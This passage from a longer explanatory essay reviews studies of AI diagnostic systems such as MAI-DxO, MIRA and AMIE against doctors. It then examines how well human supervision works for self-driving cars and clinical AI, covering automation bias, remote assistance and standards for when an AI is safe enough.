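A separate language model, the *gatekeeper*, holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it. It turns down vague requests, so a participant has to order a specific blood test rather than "blood work". If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the rest of the case. An earlier version replied "Not Available", but participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track.

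Another model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or 5, meaning it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. The benchmark also calculates the total cost, at $300 per visit plus the price of each test.

### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, isn't a medical model of its own. It is an *orchestrator*, software that directs an existing language model through a series of steps. The model plays five members of a panel of doctors:

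- **Hypotheses.** This role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- **Test choice.** It picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading candidates.
- **Challenge.** It looks for evidence against the favorite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- **Cost.** It proposes cheaper tests that would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that probably wouldn't help.
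- **Checking.** It makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After the five roles have debated, the system asks more questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues published a transcript of MAI-DxO working on a case from June 2025. A 63-year-old woman was short of breath and swollen, and scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys, heart and aorta. After three rounds of questions, the system's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. It ordered a cheap blood test for the antibody involved, and the result was normal.

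The system then dropped that disease to third place and moved Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body, to the top. It ordered a biopsy and X-rays of her leg bones, because Erdheim–Chester disease typically changes those bones in a way that lymphoma, the main alternative, seldom does. Both results fitted Erdheim–Chester disease.

The panel can also keep a model from settling on its first diagnosis too early. In another case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model proposed a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model included poisoning inside the hospital among its possible diagnoses in the first round. A question about hand sanitizer led the simulated patient to admit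 drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the panel helps.

### The results against doctors

In the 2025 preprint, 21 doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, got 19.9% of the cases right. The best of them reached 41%. The versions of MAI-DxO that used o3 and could order tests scored between 79.9% and 85.5%.

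The doctors had a serious handicap because they couldn't look things up, as they would in practice. The researchers had banned search engines and other outside resources to stop them from finding the published answers. The doctors also spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case, although there was no time limit, and might have tried harder with a real patient.

Microsoft's later paper, published in *Science* in October 2026, removed part of that handicap by letting generalists use textbooks and internet searches. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard cases. According to Park (2026) in the Korean news article *Better Than Doctors*, generalists were right in 22% without these references and 36% with them. References closed 14 points of the 61-point gap between generalists and MAI-DxO, about a quarter.

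On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. The smaller gap makes sense if the AI's biggest advantage is in recognizing diseases that a generalist might see once in a career. But 33 points is still a large gap, and these cases are closer to ordinary hospital work.

### How much of the gain comes from the model

Most of MAI-DxO's advantage in accuracy over doctors comes from the language model inside it. In the 2025 preprint, o3 scored 78.6% by itself with a simple prompt. Adding the standard panel raised this to 81.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. So o3 alone accounted for about 59 of the 62 points separating the standard MAI-DxO from the doctors. This comparison is rough, because the models worked on all 304 cases and the doctors on only the most recent 56. Running several panels and combining their answers raised the score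 to 85.5%, a statistically significant improvement.

The panel did more to reduce costs. It cut o3's average cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735, and a version with a budget scored 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, compared with an average of $2,963 for the doctors. Across models from several companies, the panel raised scores by an average of 11 percentage points, with larger gains for weaker models.

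The *Science* paper's data also show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that MAI-DxO's gains were limited in emergency cases. A hospital that already had a strong model could probably get most of this accuracy without MAI-DxO, but might still want it to keep the model from ordering too many tests.

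### Could the models have seen the answers?

The journal's cases are online, though behind a paywall, so a model could have learned some of them during training. Nori and colleagues therefore hid the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 from the development team until the design was final. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The standard MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on them, slightly better than its 81.9% on the full set, so memorization can't explain much of that result.

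GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are newer than o3, so their training data may include cases that o3's did not. The hidden cases are therefore a weaker check for memorization in the 2026 results. But 83% is no higher than o3's score on mostly unseen cases, so there is little reason to think memorization inflated it.

### The missing specialists

Both Microsoft studies compared the AI with generalists. In a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle most cases this hard. A family doctor who refers such a patient to the right clinic has done the job well, but the missing diagnosis would count as a failure on SDBench.

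Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that no single doctor could master the full range of cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital. This is a good defense of the AI's breadth, but it doesn't show that the AI is better than the care these patients would actually get, because nobody tested a team of specialists on the same cases.

The comparison with generalists is more relevant where patients can't easily see a specialist, such as in remote areas. It also matters at the start of an illness, because a generalist who never suspects a rare disease may send the patient to the wrong specialist.

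### Tidy findings and no healthy patients

The gatekeeper made up the 63-year-old woman's antibody result, biopsy report and leg X-rays, and it had access to the correct diagnosis when it did so. The biopsy report reads like a textbook description of Erdheim–Chester disease. A real biopsy might miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive, and real patients forget things and contradict themselves.

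A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. This makes obvious hints unlikely, but the findings could still be clearer than real ones. The human participants used the same gatekeeper, so clearer findings would have helped them too. They may have helped the AI more if a model is better at matching textbook patterns than at dealing with ambiguous results.

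The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every patient in the 304 cases was ill. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 people who see a doctor about headaches have a dangerous cause. An AI that caught all five but wrongly suspected something dangerous in 10% of the others would send about 100 people for unnecessary tests. It could still get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of sick people.

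### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

MIRA, a system developed mainly by researchers in Germany, worked on more common diseases and did more of a doctor's job. It is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it in a sandbox, a copy of a hospital record system with no connection to live patients. MIRA could order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit patients, choosing from more than 85,000 options.

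The cases came from real hospital records, but another AI model played the patients, answering questions from the history in each patient's notes. MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of 574 cases. It matched in 98.6% of the 148 appendicitis cases, but in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

The researchers also gave 311 of the cases to two groups of doctors, who worked under the same conditions as MIRA:

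| | MIRA | Four board-certified doctors | Six doctors of mixed seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis only | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Ordered the blood tests in the record | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

MIRA may have done better partly because it gathered more evidence from blood tests than the doctors did (last row), though it ordered only about half of those the real patients had received. Software can order another test with almost no effort, whereas a doctor working through hundreds of simulated cases may stop sooner than they would with a real patient. However, the doctors requested slightly more imaging than MIRA did.

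Every patient had one of eight diseases, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. Real emergency departments also see people with several illnesses at once and people with nothing seriously wrong. The results don't show how well MIRA would perform on these patients.

The simulated patients mentioned earlier tests or another doctor's suspicions in 3.3% of conversations overall, but in 22.2% of those about pancreatic cancer. Such hints were too rare to explain a ten-point gap, and the doctors could get them too. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which compared a new agent with a later version of MIRA, excluded admissions in which the patient's history disclosed the diagnosis.

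The records might also have been in the training data of the model MIRA uses. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely, because researchers have to register for access, but they can't rule it out and say the accuracy may be an upper bound. Even so, MIRA's results suggest substantial progress since an earlier study, which used records from the same dataset and concluded that language models weren't reliable enough to manage complex cases by themselves.

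In a separate test, a modified version of MIRA decided whether 80 simulated patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung needed to stay in the hospital. It admitted all 38 who did, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they would fill beds quickly. And because only 38 patients needed admission, the true miss rate could still be almost 8%, even though the test found no misses.

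### Evidence from real cases

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 tested an OpenAI reasoning model on actual cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Using real cases avoided the problem of invented test results. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study didn't test what would happen if the model were involved in their care.

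A less favorable study by Rao and colleagues appeared in *JAMA Network Open* the same year. According to M3 Global Research's summary, models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible, and the researchers concluded that the models weren't ready to make clinical decisions autonomously. MAI-DxO's challenge role is meant to prevent such premature diagnoses. The two findings are compatible because a model can be right more often than doctors and still be overconfident in the cases it gets wrong.

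### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients by text. Most of its early results came from simulated consultations with actors. In a 2026 *Nature* study, it managed care over three outpatient visits. It also scored 58% on the harder questions in a medication test, compared with 48% for primary care doctors who could look things up, according to Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*.

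*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms, summarized its understanding so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

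Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the results were:

| AMIE's list of possible diagnoses | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis came first | 55 | 56% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 73 | 75% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top seven | 88 | 90% |

AMIE's first guess was right much less often than MAI-DxO's or MIRA's final answer. But AMIE worked only from a conversation, with no physical examination or new tests. A list of seven possible diseases that includes the right one is much more useful to a doctor, who can examine the patient and narrow it down, than to a patient at home with no doctor.

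The 90% figure may also be too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment that no test had confirmed. The doctors could see AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, which may have influenced some of those judgments. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, although it was still high for patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by a test.

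Other doctors then rated AMIE's work and the clinic doctors' work without knowing which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment plans, but the clinic doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison favored the clinic doctors, who could examine their patients and read AMIE's notes, while AMIE had no examination or doctors' notes to work from. Matching the doctors despite this disadvantage is impressive, but it doesn't show that AMIE would do as well without them.

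A doctor watched every chat and could step in if a patient seemed to be at risk. The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. They commented to patients three times, once to correct AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come.

The study also left out many patients who might be hardest for a chatbot. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and people with mental health complaints or known pregnancies couldn't take part. Participants needed to have English as their main language and a computer or other device besides a phone.

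### When members of the public use a chatbot

A model that diagnoses well by itself may be much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to tell it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

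The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, but people using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5%. The chatbots alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%. People with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some users left out important details, as patients often do. A doctor would normally ask about them, but a chatbot may answer the first message without asking. The chatbots also tended to offer several possibilities, and users didn't always pick the right one.

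The participants were imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms may describe them better. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old now. But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem, because these models already had most of what they needed. AMIE's approach is more promising because the system leads the interview and checks its understanding before suggesting a diagnosis. Its success in Boston doesn't prove that this approach solves the problem, since those patients also had a doctor to interpret the advice.

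### What a hospital trial would need to show

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess and compare its recommendations with doctors', according to Begeek. The test would show whether the system stays accurate when records are incomplete and patients are confusing. It could also show how often the system raises false alarms, which SDBench can't measure.

Better recommendations might not improve patients' health. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes. A correct diagnosis changes little if the illness would have gone away anyway or has no effective treatment. Reaching it can even do harm if the tests are risky.

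The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the AI and then counted deaths, disabilities and unnecessary procedures. If misdiagnosis seriously harmed 1% of patients and the AI cut that to 0.5%, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AMIE study had 100 patients and no control group.

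## Does a human supervisor make these systems safer?

A human supervisor helps most when the AI makes frequent mistakes and the person has time to form an independent view. As the AI improves, people tend to pay it less attention, and more of their corrections are mistakes. Supervision works best when no one person has to watch everything.

### Watching a car that rarely needs help

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator,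 who was looking down toward her phone. The operator looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was traveling at 45 mph (20 meters per second) and was about 113 meters away when the software first detected her. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 59 meters to stop. One second before impact, the car was about 20 meters away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

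The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticized Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber had turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which left the operator as the last safeguard. After the crash, Uber made both features available while its software was driving. This is a better remedy than telling operators to concentrate harder, because a long, dull shift doesn't make automatic braking less effective.

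Psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare events since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Suppose a driver has to correct a car's software once every 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a month. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, that falls to about once a year, and after hundreds of uneventful trips the driver will have come to believe that looking away is safe.

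Drivers of ordinary consumer cars have the same difficulty. In March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Mustangs hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the software braked or steered away (CNN, 2026), and the system meant to detect distracted drivers missed glances away from the road. One driver was also drunk and using a phone, so automation wasn't the only cause of that crash.

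Better monitoring would help, but a driver who is looking at the road may still be thinking about something else. A driver who notices a warning also needs time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that made them look away. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, and faster if they had already practiced a takeover in the experiment.

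Takeover times varied more between people in conditions where the average was longer. A warning that gives the average driver just enough time will therefore be too short for many others, especially those who were reading. At 65 mph, the car travels another 29 meters for every extra second a driver needs.

### What remote staff can do

A robotaxi has no driver who might get bored. Waymo's remote assistance staff don't watch for danger. They answer a question from one car and then move on to another. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the software plans to do next.

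In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote operations. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff can only give information and advice. The replies show that companies draw the line in different places:

| Company | Usual help | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Gives advice when a truck asks for it | None |
| May Mobility | Suggests maneuvers or approves ones the vehicle proposes | None |
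| Zoox | Assesses the scene or suggests a path | None |
| Waymo | Answers questions or suggests a path | Can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; unused outside training as of February |
| Tesla | Gives advice, changes the path or nudges the car a short distance | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |

Tesla's direct control is closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. Tesla says in its reply that direct control lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This could clear a blocked street sooner, but it depends much more on the quality of the video connection.

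Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Some vehicles would have been parked or charging, and the company treats the actual ratio as confidential. Its fleet has grown since then.

If each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time and 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour, 70 agents are busy about 36% of the time. But if 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost 11 minutes, and by then cars answered earlier may have reached the next dark traffic light and asked again.

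A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused this kind of surge. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Workers or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers to calls on its hotline for first responders.

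More staff would shorten the wait for help but might not clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. An agent who helps one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

### What the Senate inquiry found

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead people, because its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the number of requests. Waymo could instead publish how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, which would better show how much the cars depend on people.

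Markey's report also criticized Waymo for basing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. The median delay in sending a signal one way was 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the US. The extra tenth of a second probably matters little, since reading a question and answering it takes seconds and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Delay matters more when staff can control the car directly, as at Tesla, which didn't disclose its figures.

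Every company said its software would reject dangerous advice. Markey doubts this in his report because a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. His doubt is justified, because a car asks for help when it is unsure and so may struggle to recognize a wrong answer. A rule against overseas staff wouldn't have prevented the mistake, since the agent was in Michigan. A car could instead stay stopped for as long as its own cameras detect a school bus's extended stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer.

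California's new rules set training standards for remote staff. The state first proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants, but the final version requires one only for drivers, while assistants need an ordinary license, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Exempting assistants makes sense if they only give advice, but the school bus incident shows that an assistant's one-word answer can decide what the car does.

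Remote staff are more useful once the immediate danger has passed. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo hit a student, who had minor injuries. The car braked by itself, and no remote agent could have reacted in time to prevent the collision. After the collision, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

### Why doctors don't always benefit from good advice

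A 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open* by Ethan Goh and colleagues suggested that supervisors need more than time to question what a machine has done. Doctors usually have more of that time than drivers, so supervision should work better in medicine. In the trial, fifty doctors worked through written cases, and the researchers randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The trial ran for a month in late 2023, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*.

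Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Part of the explanation may be that the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Some doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. If so, those doctors needed to rely on the AI more. But encouraging doctors to trust it could make them worse at catching its mistakes.

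### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues measured it in a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

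Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the harm came from the three cases with planted errors, wrong advice lowered accuracy in those cases by about 28 points.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The control group's score includes any benefit from good suggestions, so the misled doctors might not have scored 28 points higher by themselves. But half of the misled group's cases came with wrong advice, which might have made those doctors suspicious. They could be less careful with a system that had been right for six months.

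Experience may help doctors resist wrong advice from an AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes a test in which doctors and medical students judged photographs of eardrums with suggestions from a made-up AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but didn't mislead the most experienced doctors. However, experienced family doctors are familiar with common ear infections, and they might be easier to mislead about a disease they have never seen.

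Automation bias is hard to detect in everyday practice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of earlier research, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which doctors could see a list of diagnoses from an AI. The doctors chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits. That could mean that the AI was usually right, that doctors tended to copy it, or both. A hospital can't distinguish between these explanations if it counts only how often its doctors agree with the software.

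### Faster, but no more accurate

Prof. Valmed is a medical language model that European regulators have certified to support diagnosis. The ALLIANCE trial, reported in a 2026 preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three difficult rheumatology cases with the software or with their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

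Doctors who used the Prof. Valmed software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for a control group using ordinary resources, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among doctors who used the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the control group. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the doctors added nothing measurable to its accuracy.

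Saving almost two minutes is a benefit if the doctor spends the time with the patient. But the doctors who used the software were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses and only 33% accurate. An overconfident doctor may stop looking for other explanations too soon. The trial used only three cases, all of rare or unusual diseases, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in an ordinary clinic.

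An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a better result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reported that medical students who used a language model for rheumatology cases were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the students with conventional resources. They may have used the extra time to question the model's suggestions, but the two trials differed in too many ways to show that time explains the better result.

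In a large Swiss study, another diagnostic software system had no measurable advantage over usual practice in emergency rooms, according to the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*.

### When the AI checks the doctor

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reversed the roles by having an AI tool check its clinicians' decisions. The tool, built on an OpenAI model, reviewed their notes in the background and interrupted only when it found a possible mistake. A 2025 study by Robert Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

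This design depends less on people staying alert because the clinician examines the patient and reaches a view before any warning appears. It still works only if clinicians take the warnings seriously, and Penda had to encourage its staff to use the tool. The reviewers judged written records, so better note-taking might explain some of the improvement. Patients didn't report a clear difference in how they recovered.

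### When teams beat the better partner

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on human-AI teams doing many kinds of task. The teams usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

When people were better than the AI, adding the AI tended to improve their results, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. Teams of people and AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as text.

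A hospital could therefore find that doctors using AI diagnose more accurately than doctors alone but less accurately than the AI alone. The first result is a good reason to give doctors the software, but it doesn't show that doctors improve the software's diagnoses. Most of these experiments used older AI systems and brief tasks, though, and few participants had long experience with the weaknesses of the AI they used.

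### A simple break-even model

A reviewer can change the error rate in two ways, by correcting the AI's mistakes and by overturning its right answers. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right answers, then:

*error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f*

Suppose the reviewer fixes half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the right answers. These numbers are only illustrative.

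| AI's error rate | Errors removed (percentage points) | Errors added (percentage points) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 6.8% |
| 4% | 2 | 1.9 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5% |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of a poor system but multiplies those of a very good one by two and a half. Review makes no difference to the total number of errors when the AI's error rate, *e*, equals *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), which is 3.8% here. Below that rate, the AI makes so few mistakes that the reviewer adds more errors than they fix.

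In the model, the reviewer looks at every case, all errors are equally harmful, and the reviewer's habits stay the same as the AI improves. Any of these could be false in practice. If missing one of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as overturning a right answer, as could be true in cancer screening, the break-even falls to about 0.4%.

Automation bias affects both how many of the AI's errors a reviewer catches and how many of its right answers they overturn. A reviewer who catches only 10% of errors but still overturns 2% of right answers does more harm than good unless the AI is wrong at least 17% of the time. But someone who seldom disagrees with the AI will probably overturn fewer right answers too. If both rates fall in the same proportion, the break-even point stays the same and the reviewer has less effect. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on errors, but still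 costs money and may reassure patients that somebody checked.

Human review can also do harm by causing delays. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks at dark traffic lights as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. After the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced that the company was adapting the checks to its current scale. Even if human agents had answered every check correctly, the delays could have outweighed the benefit.

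### Reviewing fewer cases

The most direct way to improve the balance is to have people review only the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases overall, and it can pick out the 5% of cases it is least sure about, in which it is wrong 15% of the time. If the reviewer from the table checks only those cases, they remove 0.38 percentage points of error and add 0.09, so the overall error rate falls to about 0.7%. If they reviewed every case, the error rate would rise to 2.5%.

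Sweden's mammography trial used a version of selective review, keeping the second radiologist mainly for the highest-risk images. Selective review can't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the example, a quarter of all errors are in cases that no person reviews. Having people check a random sample of those cases would show whether that share is growing.

### Independent second opinions

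Another option is for the doctor and the AI to reach their conclusions separately and then look harder at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the doctor 15%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, but they will disagree in nearly a fifth, and someone needs the time and skill to settle those disagreements. In practice, both would be wrong more often than this, because the same blurred scan or misleading symptom can fool them both.

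In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, each clinician and the AI assessed the case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The order made little difference, which is mildly surprising if seeing the AI's answer first makes people defer to it. The trial also did not show that the teams did better than the AI alone.

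### Approving consultations that an AI has prepared

Google's g-AMIE is a version of AMIE, a chatbot that has interviewed real patients in Boston. It separates the interview from the medical decision. g-AMIE questions the patient by text but has instructions not to give individual medical advice. It then drafts a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A doctor later reads and edits these and decides what to tell the patient. Because the doctor doesn't have to follow the conversation live, one doctor could oversee many more patients.

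Elahe Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 2025, using 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did the same interviewing under the same restrictions. Evaluators rated g-AMIE's interviews and draft plans more highly than the clinicians', and the final decisions were better when the supervising doctor worked from g-AMIE's drafts. Supervision also took less time than a full consultation. However, the human interviewers were at a disadvantage because they weren't used to collecting information without giving advice.

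A doctor who approves a well-written plan in two minutes may miss something they would have noticed in a conversation, such as a patient hesitating before answering a question about alcohol. A clinic could test for this by occasionally planting a serious error in a plan and stopping it before it reached the patient. Approval would be a real safeguard if doctors caught nine out of ten of these errors, but the clinic would need a different check if they caught only one.

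## How safe must an AI be before the human steps back?

Replacing people with an AI that does less harm will usually mean that fewer people get hurt. But the AI may hurt some people who would otherwise have been safe, and a short trial can miss its rarest and worst mistakes. The evidence required before the human steps back should therefore depend on how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone could undo it.

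### Four standards of "safe enough"

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, including 5 road workers, and driverless cars would kill 60, including 10 road workers. Switching to driverless cars would mean 40 fewer deaths a year overall, but 5 more among road workers. If all the human drivers were sober and attentive, they might kill about 45 people a year, based on Koopman's estimate for unimpaired drivers.

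| Standard | Deaths it would allow | Do the cars pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average human | Fewer than 100 | Yes |
| Better than a careful, competent human | Fewer than 45 | No |
| No worse for any group | No more than 5 road workers, and no rise in any other group | No |
| Near-perfect (here, 90% fewer deaths) | No more than 10 | No |

Being safer than the average human driver is the right test of whether self-driving cars will reduce total deaths, provided they replace average drivers. If they mainly replace sober taxi drivers or train trips, deaths could rise even if they pass that test.

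Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter standard of a careful and competent driver. This is closer to what people expect from a professional, since few passengers would accept a taxi driver only slightly better than an average that includes drunk drivers. In the example, though, insisting on this standard would mean 40 more deaths a year for as long as people kept driving as they do now.

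Requiring that no group becomes less safe would protect the road workers, whose extra deaths don't show in the total. A company could often meet this standard by narrowing the operational design domain. If the cars stayed away from road works, worker deaths would return to about 5, and the cars would still prevent most of the 45 other deaths. But no standard can protect every individual. Early airbags saved far more people than they killed, but they killed some children who would otherwise have survived low-speed crashes. Carmakers redesigned the airbags rather than removing them.

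Waiting for near-perfect cars would lose the same 40 lives a year, probably for much longer. Waiting makes more sense where people lose little by it, such as where good care is already easy to get. In this example, the best choice is to release the cars, keep them away from road works and raise the standard as they improve.

### The case for releasing cars early

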